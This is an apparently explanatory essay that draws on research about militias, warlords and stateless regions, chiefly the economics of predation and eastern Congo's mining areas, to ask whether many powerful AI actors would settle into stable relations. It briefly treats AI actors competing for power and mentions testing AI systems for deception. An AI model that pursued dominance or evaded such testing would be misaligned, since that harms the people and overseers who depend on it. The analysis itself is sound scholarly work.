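# What weak-state and stateless regions suggest about stability among many powerful AI actors

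## The question and the terms it needs

In parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Libya, Somalia and Haiti, several armed groups control neighboring territory, and no government is strong enough to make them obey. Some of these groups raid each other and rob the people who live nearby. Others have settled their boundaries and collect something like a tax. Economists, anthropologists and political scientists have studied such places to learn whether many roughly equal actors, each able to use force and with nobody above them, settle into stable relations or prey on each other.

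People who think about the future of artificial intelligence have also come to ask this question. Much of their early writing assumed a unipolar scenario, in which one AI system, or one group controlling AI, dominates all others. A multipolar scenario has several or many powerful AI actors, none able to dominate the rest. The term "AI actor" covers both AI systems that pursue goals on their own and organisations or states whose power rests on AI. An army that runs on AI still has generals who want to live. A self-directed AI system may not have that desire, so a finding about human rivals could apply to the army but not to the system.

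### Few AIs or very many

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in his *Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), sorted AI futures into "AI monotheism", where one system improves itself until it far outstrips everything else, and "AI polytheism", where many AIs compete. In January 2026 he divided polytheism into two forms, which he treats as ends of a scale. At one end is an oligopoly, in which a handful of distinct AIs compete in rough balance and each has to consider what every other one will do. At the other end, there are so many AIs that no single one matters much. They either deal with each other as people do in a market economy or copy themselves until resources run short and selection determines which kinds persist. Game theory suits the oligopoly, where a few players watch one another, while the second form calls for the economics and biology of large populations.

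Whether a leading developer pulls away from its rivals depends partly on how long its lead is relative to the time capabilities take to double. Suppose two developers' systems both double in capability every T months, and one developer is L months ahead. The leader's system is then 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower's. With a three-month lead, that factor is about 1.2 if the doubling time is a year and about 8,000 if it is a week. The smaller figure is the better guide as long as training a new model takes months. Weaker rivals can also combine against a leader that could beat any one of them alone.

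People disagree about whether a multipolar world would be safer than one dominant AI. Those who fear a multipolar world argue that an AI that spends part of its resources on human welfare may lose ground to one that spends none, and that nobody can ensure that every AI in a large population has decent aims. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes the dangers of a unipolar world. Ruthless people fight their way to the top of the dominant organisation, and a single accident or break-in can bring down everything. One organisation also tests its AI for deception less thoroughly than a whole field of competitors would, and rivals who already hold civilisation-destroying weapons may strike first. Some also hope that several AIs would check one another to people's benefit. Much of this dispute depends on how equals treat each other and bystanders when nobody can stop them, and there is a long human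 record of that.

### Weak states, armed actors and predation

A weak state is a recognised government that cannot control force or collect taxes in much of its territory. Seth Kaplan (2025), in *Piecemeal Transitions in an Age of State Disintegration*, names Libya, Yemen, Somalia, Afghanistan, Haiti and the Congo among today's fragile states. Kaplan argues that most fragile states kept a tolerable peace for long stretches after independence because the government, though weak, was usually stronger than its opponents. Since then, militias and gangs have acquired better weapons, phones and social media to organise with, and income from smuggling, illicit mining and extortion, while the governments have hardly improved. On this view, a government can lose control of its territory without getting worse at governing. Kaplan argues mostly from examples, and his conflict figures cover only 2007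 to 2022, too short a period to test a claim about the decades since independence.

A stateless region is a place where no body successfully claims the sole right to use force. It can lie inside a weak state, as much of Somalia did after 1991. Kaplan notes that before European conquest, weak states or none at all prevailed across large areas of Southeast Asia, Africa, Central Asia and Arabia. The Ashanti, who ruled around present-day Ghana for two centuries, thought of power as circles spreading from a centre, with less control further out. Elsewhere, neighbouring rulers sometimes claimed the same land without fighting over it. However, Kaplan is collecting arrangements that worked and does not count the ones that failed.

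An armed actor is any group that can take or hold resources by force, such as a militia, a warlord and his followers, a clan, a gang, or an army unit. Army units count because unpaid soldiers can set up a roadblock as easily as rebels can.

Predation means taking wealth by force without leaving the victim able or willing to produce more. Suppose a farmer harvests ten sacks of grain. If a militia takes two sacks every year and keeps other thieves away, it is extorting her, but she will plant again. If it takes all ten, including the seed grain, it is preying on her. It is also preying on her if it leaves the seed but comes so often and unpredictably that she gives up planting. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on the difference between bandits who move on and bandits who stay. Other models of armed rivalry depend on how much a slightly greater fighting effort raises the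 chance of winning.

Discussions of "stability" tend to conflate two outcomes, though one can occur without the other. Order among the armed means that armed actors rarely fight each other and expect this to last. Protection of the unarmed means that civilians are rarely killed or robbed, whatever the armed actors do to each other. Two militias that agree on a border may stop fighting each other while each continues robbing the villages on its own side.

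Mindanao, in the southern Philippines, is a milder and less clear-cut case. A peace process between the government and the main rebel movement led to an autonomous region there. Yet the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that deals with all sides in armed conflicts, found that clan rivalries, local violence and armed groups outside the agreement still disrupt daily life. "The fight is now in the stomach," one resident told its researchers. Order among the armed is incomplete in Mindanao, so the case does not separate that order from how the unarmed fare. Still, a count of only the battles between the signatories would miss most of what the residents complained of. In a multipolar AI scenario, the unarmed would be the people who control no powerful AI, and a lasting balance among AI actors might do nothing for them.

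### How many people live among armed groups

Each year the ICRC asks its delegations around the world about the armed groups they deal with. Matthew Bamber-Zryd's *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025* (2025) reported more than 380 groups "of humanitarian concern" and estimated that 204 million people, about one in forty worldwide, live in areas that such groups control or contest. Of these people, 74 million live under an armed group's full control and 130 million in contested areas, meaning areas where armed groups challenge the state's authority and seek to replace it through violence. ICRC's *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups* (2025) counted 383 groups in more than 60 countries and put the number of people 30 million above the 2021 figure. ICRC's *Navigating violence* (2025) uses "contested" more loosely, for the areas where all of the roughly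 200 million people live.

The regions differ a good deal, as Bamber-Zryd found:

| Region | Armed groups | People under full control (millions) | People in contested areas (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 158 | 43 | 68 |
| Near and Middle East | 85 | 23 | 13 |
| Americas | 72 | 2 | 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 58 | 6 | 15 |

Most of the people affected in the Near and Middle East live under a group that has won control of its territory, but hardly any of those in the Americas do.

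Year-to-year changes deserve little weight. A year earlier, ICRC (2024) estimated 210 million people and more than 450 groups. Bamber-Zryd attributes the drop in the number of groups mainly to changes in method, the ICRC's reduced capacity and mergers among the groups. He describes the data as a snapshot of what delegations encounter, not a full academic study.

Many of these groups are settled, and the typical armed group of the 2020s is evidently not a band that loots a village and disappears. Among the groups that control or contest territory, 81% have done so for at least four years. About 85% of all the groups provide public services, provide or impose security, or collect taxes. About two-thirds impose some kind of security, half collect taxes, and a third offer a way to settle disputes, but only 15% provide health care and 13% education.

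That is weaker evidence for order than it seems. A snapshot overrepresents long-lived groups, because a group that lasts twenty years appears in twenty annual surveys, while one that collapses within a year appears in one at most. "Imposing security" can mean running a night patrol or a checkpoint where gunmen rob people. The survey shows how widespread the phenomenon is, but it doesn't measure how often the groups fight each other or how many civilians they killed, so it is little help in judging outcomes.

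The ICRC's interviews come closer to those. In field research in Cameroon, Iraq and the Philippines in 2024 and 2025, people in contested areas told ICRC staff that they live with uncertain lines of authority and the fear of reprisals, and that one side or the other brands them as collaborators. In many such areas, people can't rely on either the state or the armed groups for health care, schooling or identity papers, and those without papers struggle to travel or to prove who they are. A village chief in Cameroon called it "running away from fire, running into water". Rivalry between armed actors plainly harms civilians in these places. Because the research covered only contested areas, it cannot settle whether people fare better under a single undisputed armed group.

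Many contested areas also have only one rebel group and a much stronger national army. Fewer than 204 million people must therefore live among several evenly matched rivals, the situation that matters here, but the ICRC does not count them separately. By its figures, the average affected country has about six armed groups, which puts most of the human evidence near the oligopoly end of Millidge's scale. Even a city with hundreds of gangs is a poor model for billions of AIs that can copy themselves.

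### How a militia can be evidence about AI

A case from a weak-state or stateless region can bear on AI if it helps to show which conditions made order or predation more likely among human armed actors, and how they did so. The researcher can then ask whether AI actors would face the same conditions, and whether the mechanism would still work if they did. An argument from resemblance would fail, because members of a Congolese militia, unlike AI systems, need food, have relatives, and cannot be restored after they die.

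Suppose that armed groups loot less when they expect to hold their territory next year, because a farmer left with her seed grain will pay again after the next harvest. An AI actor might also be very sure of keeping what it holds, but if machines do all its production, it has no farmer to spare and this reason for restraint disappears. A different finding, that rivals keep the peace when each can see what the others are preparing, might apply to AI actors with little change. It might even hold more strongly for programs that can read each other's code than it did for warlords. Both findings concern armed men in poor countries, so how closely those men resemble software doesn't determine which finding applies to AI actors.

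Even the human half of the argument is hard to establish. Regions differ in hundreds of ways, researchers can't assign warlords to villages at random, and an apparent balance among local rivals may depend on a foreign army across the border. The most convincing evidence comes from changes within one place, such as when the price of a mineral changes or a competitor arrives while the villages and militias stay the same. A persuasive explanation of a single country's history is much weaker evidence, because several other explanations usually fit that history too.

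Militias and other armed groups are useful to study because they form, split, merge and collapse often enough for researchers to compare many of them. They also live among unarmed people whom they can rob or protect, so researchers can observe both outcomes at once. States also have no ruler above them, and international relations scholars have long worked on the problem, but there are only about 200 states, few are close to equal in strength, and they seldom disappear.

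Five groups of cases supply most of the evidence: the militias of eastern Congo; Somalia and its breakaway north, Somaliland; medieval Iceland, together with the Nuer, a herding people of what is now South Sudan; the warlords of Afghanistan, Tajikistan and Georgia in the 1990s; and the gangs of Medellín in Colombia and Port-au-Prince in Haiti. These cases are useful because they turned out differently and are well documented. If all of them had been peaceful, nobody could tell which of their common features had kept the peace. The records include village surveys, interviews with fighters and court documents, and several of the cases also have formal models that can be compared with the records.

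Because the cases were picked for contrast, they cannot be used to estimate how often armed rivals settle down in general. Bamber-Zryd reports that insecurity prevents the ICRC from dealing at all with 13% of the armed groups it tracks and partly restricts its work with another 41%. Survey researchers face the same insecurity, so the best-documented places are probably somewhat calmer than the rest.

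## What models of armed competition predict

Economists who model armed rivalry reduce a warlord's decisions to how much to take from the people he controls, how many fighters to hire, and whether to attack his neighbour. Their models leave out nearly everything that makes Somalia different from Haiti, but they identify conditions under which armed rivals should settle down or turn to looting, and researchers can look for those conditions in real places. The models' predictions conflict, usually because of one or two assumptions that are easy to miss.

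### Bandits who stay

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, began with China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. They taxed people heavily and kept much of the money for themselves. Yet by Olson's account, most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang much preferred him to the roving army of a bandit called White Wolf, which Feng defeated. Olson wanted to know why people would prefer a warlord who stayed and kept taxing them to bandits who robbed them and moved on.

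A roving bandit loots a place and moves on. He has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit would take it. A stationary bandit stays, taxes regularly and keeps other looters out. Even without any goodwill, he protects farmers' lives and leaves them their seed grain because he wants to tax next year's harvest.

How long he expects to stay makes all the difference. Suppose a village's wealth of 100 grows by 20% a year, and a bandit arrives when it has reached 120. He can take all 120, after which nothing grows back, or take 20 every year for as long as he holds the village. Let δ be his yearly discount factor (what a unit of income next year is worth to him today) and p his security of tenure, the chance that he still controls the village a year from now. Taxing is then worth

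20 + 20δp + 20(δp)² + … = 20 / (1 − δp).

This exceeds 120 when δp is more than 5/6. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bandit prefers to tax only if p exceeds about 88%. At that threshold, he expects about eight harvests, counting the present one. The 100 he leaves in the village is an investment that returns 20% if he is still there to collect.

The threshold depends a good deal on the growth rate. If wealth grows at a rate g, the bandit taxes when p is above 1/(δ(1 + g)). He needs a 70% chance of staying if the village's wealth grows by half each year, and 96% if it grows by a tenth. At 5% growth, he loots even if he is certain to stay. In this model, even secure rulers prey on poor and stagnant places.

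In Olson's account, whether a ruler acts as a roving or a stationary bandit depends on the ruler's time horizon. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax it would yield that year, and one with no stake in the future behaves as a roving bandit. The same militia could tax a district for years and then strip it in the week before it retreats.

A stationary bandit does not treat people well either. He raises taxes until any further increase would shrink production so much that he collected less. If he receives a third of any increase in local income, he pays for patrols or bridges only while each extra dollar he spends adds at least three dollars to that income. Olson compared him to a rancher who waters and guards his cattle, rather than to a wolf. In the terms used here, the stationary bandit extorts from people but does not prey on them.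 He gives them limited protection, against predation by others.

*The Demand and Supply of Protection* (Yu, Chen and Lai, 2017) calls Olson's example "ahistorical". Feng fought White Wolf in 1914, several years before he became a warlord, and by his own account his troops fired 200,000 rounds in one battle and caused only 200 casualties. As a warlord he seldom held a place for long, and his territory changed from year to year. The paper adds that many warlords both robbed as they moved and invested tax money in the land they controlled, so they were not clearly roving or stationary.

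The argument can hold without the anecdote, and there is somewhat better evidence for it from the same period. In *Do “stationary Bandits” Promote Economic Growth?*, Diao compared Chinese counties after the sudden death in 1916 of Yuan Shikai, the general whose subordinates became many of the warlords. From then until 1927, firms grew faster in counties with at least one warlord garrison than in counties with none. Warlords may have stationed troops where business was already improving, a possibility Diao tried to rule out. But the growth of firms is weak evidence of how often soldiers robbed or killed peasants. A more direct test has since come from villages in eastern Congo.

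### What equal rivals spend on arms

Olson's stationary bandit has no serious competitor inside his territory. For several rivals of similar strength, economists use a contest function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. In the most common version, if rival i puts effort fᵢ into fighting, its share is

fᵢᵐ / (f₁ᵐ + f₂ᵐ + … + f_Nᵐ).

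The exponent m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly a small advantage in fighting effort raises the chance of winning. A side that fights twice as hard as its only opponent wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1 and 94% if m is 4. Mountains, forts and poor roads probably lower m by reducing how much a stronger attacker gains from its strength. Open ground and surprise probably raise it.

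Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, used decisiveness to explain when rivals can coexist without a ruler. By anarchy he meant an arrangement where no higher authority stops anyone from taking resources or fighting to keep them, and he regarded it as a fragile kind of order, distinct from chaos. His examples ranged from gang wars in Prohibition-era Chicago to male elephant seals. In his model, each contestant divides its effort between using the resources it holds and fighting over resources. Anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and every contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise it breaks down into either a formless state that he called "amorphy" or something more organised, such as a hierarchy.

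In a simple model, competition becomes unstable when m rises above 1 because any lead, even an accidental one, then grows each year instead of shrinking as it does when m is below 1. Suppose two rivals always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and each year's contest divides all the resources anew. If one side starts with 10% more than the other, the ratio of their resources a year later is 1.1 raised to the power m. With m at 0.5, the lead shrinks to 5% after one year and 0.3% after five. With m at 2, it grows to 21% after one year and 46% after two, and after five years the leader has 21 times as much as its rival.

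Even when the balance holds, it can be ruinous. Suppose N equal rivals each have one unit of effort to divide between arms and production, and then fight over everything that all of them have produced. Let a be the fraction that each puts into arms. A rival that moves a little more effort into arms gains m(N − 1)(1 − a)/(Na) per unit moved, because its share of the total rises. It loses 1/N, its share of the output it no longer produces. Neither side of the ledger outweighs the other when

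a = m(N − 1) / (1 + m(N − 1)).

For m up to 1, this gives the following shares of effort spent on arms:

| Decisiveness (m) | 2 rivals | 5 rivals | 10 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |

When m is 1, ten rivals end up with equal shares, each a tenth of what it would have had if nobody had armed. All of them would gain from disarming together, but each would also gain from being the only one to stay armed.

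The subsistence condition limits how many rivals such a balance can support. If each needs an income of 0.15 to survive, there is room for six rivals when m is 1 and twelve when m is 0.5. The high figures in the table depend on strong assumptions, chiefly that all output can be seized and that nobody can make a deal. They also measure the resources that go into weapons and fighters, not deaths. Ten heavily armed groups that never fired at each other would still have order among the armed, even though arming would use up much of their resources.

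Hirshleifer treated each contestant as a single decision-maker. But a militia has many members, and one who risks his life receives only part of what the militia wins, so he has a reason to hold back. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) added this problem to the model and found the opposite result. Rivals can keep both fighting and producing even when m is well above 1 and members need high incomes, probably because shirking dampens the arms race. If so, Hirshleifer's result should still hold for groups whose members all want exactly the same thing or whose leader can compel them to fight.

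Hausken also found that high decisiveness makes the balance gradually easier to upset and reduces the number of groups that can coexist. In this model, the balance is also easier to upset when groups are the same size than when their sizes differ, although people often assume that parity keeps the peace.

### Lords who compete for peasants

In the models so far, the rivals produce what they fight over, but most armed actors take from other people. *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) compares how those people fare under different kinds of armed ruler. Its first case has no ruler. Each person chooses to be a peasant or a bandit, and each peasant divides her effort between farming and guarding the crop. In the simplest example, a peasant does best by spending half her effort on guarding. She then grows half of what she could have grown undisturbed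 and keeps half of that, so she ends up with a quarter. People turn to banditry until bandits get no more than peasants. At that point, half the population are bandits and total output is a quarter of its potential.

Peasants could guard their fields with less effort if they worked together. Konrad and Skaperdas find that self-governing villages would make peasants better off than they were among bandits, if nobody else offered protection. But each person in a village of k people gets only 1/k of the benefit of her own contribution to the common defence, so these villages must stay small. When lords with private armies are around, a small village has to devote too much per person to defence, and in every example they tried it did worse than a village under a lord. A region where people had governed themselves for generations with armed strongmen nearby would be evidence against this part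 of the model.

A single ruler who hires guards can get rid of bandits, but his subjects may still be worse off than under anarchy. Suppose he is better at extracting wealth than the bandits were, so that a peasant who spends half her effort on guarding keeps only a quarter of her crop. Each peasant then spends two-thirds of her effort hiding and guarding what she has, and keeps about 15% of her potential output, compared with 25% under anarchy. If the ruler's elite enforcers make up more than a sixth of the population, total output is also lower. Olson's ruler would profit by promising to take less, because people would farm more. This ruler would also profit if people believed such a promise, but they don't, because the guards who keep bandits out can also take the crop.

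When several lords compete, each hires guards against bandits and warriors against the other lords, and new lords enter as long as lords earn more than farmers. In an ordinary market, this kind of competition would lower prices, but here it increases the number of warriors. Konrad and Skaperdas prove that, even if lords extract no more efficiently than bandits did, entry continues until output has fallen almost to its level under anarchy. The lords and their men consume nearly everything that protection saves. In their worked example, greater decisiveness (a higher m) makes matters worse, because each lord hires more warriors and fewer guards, and fewer people are left to farm.

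The result depends on peasants being unable to leave. Konrad and Skaperdas argue that this was normal for serfs and most free peasants from Mesopotamia to feudal Europe. Where people can move, a lord who takes less may attract subjects from one who takes more, and competition might then benefit the peasants. The result also depends on new lords being able to enter easily. Two lords who could keep all newcomers out would still waste resources on warriors, but some of the savings would survive.

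Wealth that does not depend on people's work can draw more of them into fighting. *An economic approach to analyzing civil wars* (Skaperdas, 2008) adds income from sources such as diamonds, drugs and foreign aid to a similar model, with m set at 1. In a simplified version without guards, 900 people live under two warlords, and each producer keeps a quarter of a unit and pays a quarter in tribute. Fighters earn what producers keep. With no outside income, 600 people produce and 300 fight. If the region also has a mine yielding 150 units, each warlord hires more fighters to win it, and 400 people produce while 500 fight. If the mine yields 450 units, all 900 people fight and nobody produces anything.

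*Warlord Competition* (Skaperdas, 2002) describes this extreme, in which competition for outside income absorbs all economic resources, and lists foreign aid as a possible cause. The danger to unarmed people is greater than the numbers indicate. In Olson's account, they are safe because the ruler needs their taxes, but a warlord who lives off a mine needs only the mine and perhaps a few hundred labourers.

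### Why a long future can bring war

Scholars of cooperation have usually thought that a long future favors peace. In the best-known version of this argument, from the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod reasoned that players who will meet repeatedly have a reason not to cheat, because the victim can retaliate next time. But a rival who has been wiped out cannot retaliate, and Skaperdas built a short example in which that can happen.

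Two adversaries face each other today and once more in the future. In each period there is a surplus of 50, and each side must spend 10 on arms because neither can trust the other to disarm. If they compromise, each gets half the surplus and nets 15. War destroys 10 of the surplus and gives each side an even chance of winning the remaining 40, so each side's expected return today is 20 minus the 10 spent on arms, or 10. If only today's returns mattered, both would prefer compromise.

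However, war also eliminates the loser, so the winner takes all 50 in the next period without arming. Before the fight, that prospect is worth an expected 25 to each side. Compromise is therefore worth 15 + 15δ and war 10 + 25δ, where δ is the weight each side puts on the future. War is better whenever δ is more than one half. If there are endless further periods, the threshold drops to one third.

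This can be reconciled with Olson's argument that armed rulers are gentler when they expect a long future, because the two models concern different decisions. Olson's bandit is deciding how much to take from a village he already controls, and his later income depends on sparing the villagers. Skaperdas's warlord is deciding what to do about a rival, and his later income may depend on destroying him. A patient warlord could sensibly tax his own villages lightly and attack his neighbour. Patience would then help protect unarmed people but make fighting between warlords more likely.

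The war would soon affect the villages too. In a fight to the death between equals, each side has about an even chance of keeping its territory, far below the 88% at which Olson's bandit starts to prefer taxing to looting. Two patient warlords who each taxed moderately in peacetime might therefore both loot once the war began, if only to keep the grain from the other.

Small changes to Skaperdas's example remove the case for war. If the winner must still spend 10 on arms afterwards because other armed groups remain, war is never better than compromise, however much the two sides value the future. The same is true if victory eliminates the loser only half the time and the two sides otherwise return to compromise, or if war destroys 20 of the surplus instead of 10. The first change matters most for a region with many rivals, because beating one of ten neighbours brings far less security than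 beating the only one. This works against the contest model's prediction that more rivals mean more spending on arms.

Skaperdas suggests that a long future helps explain why so many civil wars drag on, which he considers plausible but does not test. The median civil war lasts about seven years. Another common explanation for war, that each side misjudges the other's strength as European leaders did in 1914, fits long wars less well because years of fighting ought to correct such mistakes. Skaperdas also cites work in which people who value the future more are more likely to invest in courts, councils and other ways of managing conflict, so the overall effect of patience remains open.

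### Promises that nobody can enforce

Several of these results stem from the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot prove that it won't. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used this problem to explain wars between states, and Robert Powell and others later turned the argument into formal models. Skaperdas applies it to armed groups, which can't sign a lasting contract to limit their guns because the guns are the only means of enforcing it.

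Suppose two evenly matched militias share a valley that yields 50 a year for the next five years. A war this year would destroy 10 and give the winner the valley for good. If we leave out discounting and the cost of arms, war is worth half of 240, or 120, to each side, and splitting the harvest peacefully for five years is worth 125, so both should prefer to share.

Now suppose one militia has bought better weapons that arrive next year, after which it would win a war 80% of the time. Once they arrive, it has no reason to give its rival more than the rival could expect from fighting, which is a fifth of the remaining 190, or 38. Even if it hands over this year's entire harvest as compensation, the rival gets only 88 in all. Attacking now is worth 120 to the rival, so the rival attacks, although a fair division would leave both better off. The militia with the new weapons may intend to keep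 sharing, but it has no way to prove this.

The size of the shift matters as much as its direction. If the new weapons would raise the chance of winning only to 60%, the weaker militia could still get 76 later, and this year's harvest would bring its total to 126, enough for the deal to hold. Slow changes in strength leave room for compensation that sudden ones do not. Anything that prevents the weapons from arriving also leaves that room.

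Rulers have the same difficulty with their subjects. Olson pointed out that an autocrat can promise never to confiscate property but, by definition, no judge in his territory can hold him to it. Villagers who fear that he may be desperate next year invest less this year, even if he is secure now and means what he says. People may therefore hide their grain even from a militia that has good reason to tax moderately.

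### Whether several armed actors can keep the peace

Olson expected a balance of power to lead to one of two outcomes. If each leader can hold a territory of his own, they form small autocracies. If their followers live mixed together, or if small territories could not defend themselves, the leaders' best option is to share power. His main example was England after 1689, when no faction could defeat all the others, so they agreed on a parliament that included them all and on independent judges to protect them from each other. He also argued that small groups often keep order by agreement, because each member receives a noticeable part of the benefit and can cooperate in return when others do. In a population of a million, each person bears the full burden of her contribution but receives only a millionth of the benefit.

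In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) modelled states that all seek a single resource, which they can also use to defeat each other, and that have no outside authority to enforce their agreements. They concluded that "at least one world" exists in which such states remain secure, though they described it as abstract.

In *Designing Political Order* (World Politics, 2025), Scott Abramson, Emiel Awad and Brenton Kenkel prove that wherever a peaceful order with a monopoly of force is possible, a peaceful order with several armed actors is possible too. The order with several armed actors usually needs less spending on coercion. If they are right, people who want a single ruler for the sake of peace can't argue that nothing else would work or that a single ruler would be cheaper.

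This result is compatible with Konrad and Skaperdas's finding that competing lords waste resources, because the two concern different questions. Abramson and colleagues ask what arrangements a constitutional designer could make stable, while Konrad and Skaperdas ask what happens when each lord hires as many warriors as suits him and new lords can enter. A peaceful balance with little investment in coercion may exist without rivals reaching it. They might not reach it because, in the 2025 model, each armed actor does best as the sole holder of force, investing more in coercion than peace requires.

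*Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan 2024) presents a less hopeful model, in which players inherit power and use it to compete for resources. Their power decays unless they spend resources to maintain it. Three arrangements can last: power shared equally by all, power shared equally by a few, or one dictator. Small societies can stay equal, and competition helps them do so. In large enough societies, equality always breaks down, and power ends up with a few players or one.

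Much of this follows from the choice of contest function. In the formula used earlier, success depends on the ratio of the rivals' efforts. Papazyan uses a version in which it depends on the difference, so 20 fighters against 10 have the same advantage as 110 against 100. In the standard form of that function, a small increase in power raises a player's chance of winning, s, at a rate of s(1 − s). That rate is 0.25 between two equals, 0.09 among ten, and about 0.01 among a hundred, so players in a large crowd of equals have little reason to add power. A player who gets ahead gains more from further investment, while those behind get discouraged and give up.

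With the ratio formula, a nearly disarmed player gains a lot from its first few weapons, so weak players keep re-entering the contest. Which formula fits real militias better is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between street gangs and armies. Papazyan's other main assumption is that building power faster takes disproportionately more resources. The players are also short-lived and pass their power to the next generation, and Papazyan notes that the results change if players are very patient.

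The two recent results are compatible. Papazyan's conclusions also hold when players can divide resources by bargaining instead of fighting. A region could therefore stay peaceful while power became concentrated in a few groups, which is consistent with Abramson, Awad and Kenkel's result that peace among several armed actors is possible. There would be order among the armed throughout, but how people without weapons fared would depend largely on which groups held power and what they lived off.

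### Conditions to look for in the cases

Ten conditions in the models might explain why armed rivals behaved differently in different places. The models predict that several of these conditions shift the two outcomes in different directions, and for some conditions they make a prediction about only one outcome.

| Condition | Order among the armed | Protection of the unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Security of tenure | A long future can make it worthwhile to eliminate a rival | Secure groups gain more by taxing than by looting |
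| Source of income | Mines, drugs and aid draw in more fighters | Groups that don't need people's work have less reason to spare them |
| Decisiveness of fighting | Low decisiveness lets rivals coexist; high decisiveness lets small leads grow | High decisiveness moves men from guarding to fighting |
| Number of rivals and ease of entry | More rivals arm more, but each gains less by beating one of the others | Newcomers use up what protection saves and make tenure less secure |
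| Income above subsistence | The balance breaks down if groups can't support themselves | Slow growth makes looting more attractive than taxing |
| Finality of victory | War pays best when the loser can never return | Groups fighting for survival have reason to loot |
| Sudden shifts in strength | The side about to fall behind has reason to attack first | A ruler who expects to lose his territory has reason to strip it |
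| Discipline inside each group | Members who hold back can slow an arms race | No clear prediction |
| People's freedom to leave | No clear prediction | Rulers may have to take less to keep their subjects |
| Separate or mixed followers | Separate territories favour small autocracies; mixed ones favour power sharing | Power sharing may bring courts that limit what rulers take |

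## Eastern Congo: when armed groups tax and when they loot

Two conditions from the models, what armed actors live off and how long they expect to stay, changed abruptly in parts of eastern Congo after 2000. Each change left neighbouring villages unaffected, so economists could compare them with the villages where conditions had changed. Their studies are the most direct evidence available on why armed groups tax some villages and loot others.

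In 1998, at the start of a war that drew in nine foreign armies, rebel groups and militias took over the eastern half of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The largest of them agreed in 2003 to give up their territory and join a new national army. Some refused, and many who joined kept their old chains of command. In 2017, Jason Stearns and Christoph Vogel counted 132 active armed groups. The army adds many more armed actors, because its soldiers run protection rackets and collect illegal taxes for their own benefit, especially where there is gold, timber or coffee.

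### A militia with a tax office

The NDC-R, a militia formed in 2008, shows how far an armed group can go towards becoming a state. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018), the manuscript of an article published in 2020, describes the group using its own paperwork and conversations with its members. In September 2017, the NDC-R controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It had 2,377 fighters and administrators, about one for every sixteen taxpayers, and its weapons included 2,028 AK-47s and 1,180 spears.

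The militia's tax agency held a census in each village, collected a monthly poll tax through the village chiefs and handed out tokens as receipts, much as the Belgian colonial government had done. It also sold mining permits, charged tolls, took a weekly share of the harvest and taxed business turnover at 10%, a rate meant to compete with the Congolese state's. The militia kept a monopoly on selling beer, spirits and cigarettes. It punished theft, sexual offences, spying and tax evasion, and it had a logo and an anthem.

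*For the Army, with the Army, like the Army* (2022), a Congo Research Group report, describes the NDC-R's ties to the army, so the militia was not simply a rival of the state. The militia's records show that an armed group without international recognition can run a fairly elaborate tax system, though they don't show how its courts treated people. This raises the question of when an armed group will set up such a tax system.

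### Why coltan and gold had different effects

No government had kept statistics on any of this, so Sánchez de la Sierra's surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mines, year by year from 1995. They spent a week in each village. They trained local "history specialists", mostly elders and people who knew the mines, interviewed six to eight randomly chosen households in private, then compared all the accounts at a day-long meeting. The last interviews were in 2015, so some people were recalling events from twenty years earlier.

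Armed groups may settle where mines are valuable, but mines may also become valuable because a group protects them. To separate these effects, Sánchez de la Sierra used world prices, over which a Congolese militia has little or no influence. In 2000, electronics makers and speculators rushed to buy coltan, an ore used in Sony's new PlayStation 2, and its price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for safe assets. He compared places with and without each mineral, before and after its price rose.

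Gold is easier for a miner to hide than coltan. A coltan miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, and carriers bring it out on foot in bags weighing up to 75 kilograms. A gold miner finds between a tenth of a gram and ten grams a day and often swallows it to get it past the gunmen.

The coltan boom began with fighting. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that came under attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold areas. Armed groups then settled at the coltan mines, mainly those near airstrips, because the roads were so bad that coltan left by plane. They blocked the path out, inspected the carriers' bags, took a share and provided security at the mine. They continued to do this for several years after the boom ended. Local prices held up because traders expected a recovery and kept stockpiling ore, but Sánchez de la Sierra's analysis suggests that this does not explain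 why the groups stayed.

Miners can easily hide gold, so a customs post on the path from a mine would collect almost nothing. When the gold price rose, armed actors instead sold daily work permits at the mines, where miners could not hide that they were working. They settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent the money from the gold, on average a ten-hour walk from the mine. There they taxed market stalls and set up an administration to collect the taxes. Sánchez de la Sierra's summary of the gold boom also includes poll taxes and courts, but in his detailed results he singles out market taxes and the tax administration.

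In villages near coltan mines, the boom had the opposite effect, and armed groups dismantled the administration they already had. Sánchez de la Sierra attributes this to each group having a limited number of men. Suppose a man collecting poll tax in the village and a man guarding the path from the mine each bring in $10 a day. If the price of coltan rises sixfold, the guard brings in $60 and the collector still brings in $10, so the group moves the collector to the mine. The village then loses its tax office and perhaps the court that went with it.

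The average effects were moderate. When the coltan price doubled, a combined measure of taxation, control and protection at the mines rose by 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical difference between one place and another). When the gold price doubled, a similar measure in the villages rose by 0.33 standard deviations. In the order that followed, a single group usually controlled each mine, after a year of heavy fighting over who would hold it. These results are good evidence that taxable income gives an armed group a reason to settle and protect people, but much weaker evidence about whether several groups can share a place peacefully.

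### Whose rule made villages better off

Sánchez de la Sierra sorted the armed actors that had ruled villages into four types. "External" groups, such as the Rwandan-backed rebels of the war years, represented foreign or outside ethnic interests. An episode is one actor's period of control over one village.

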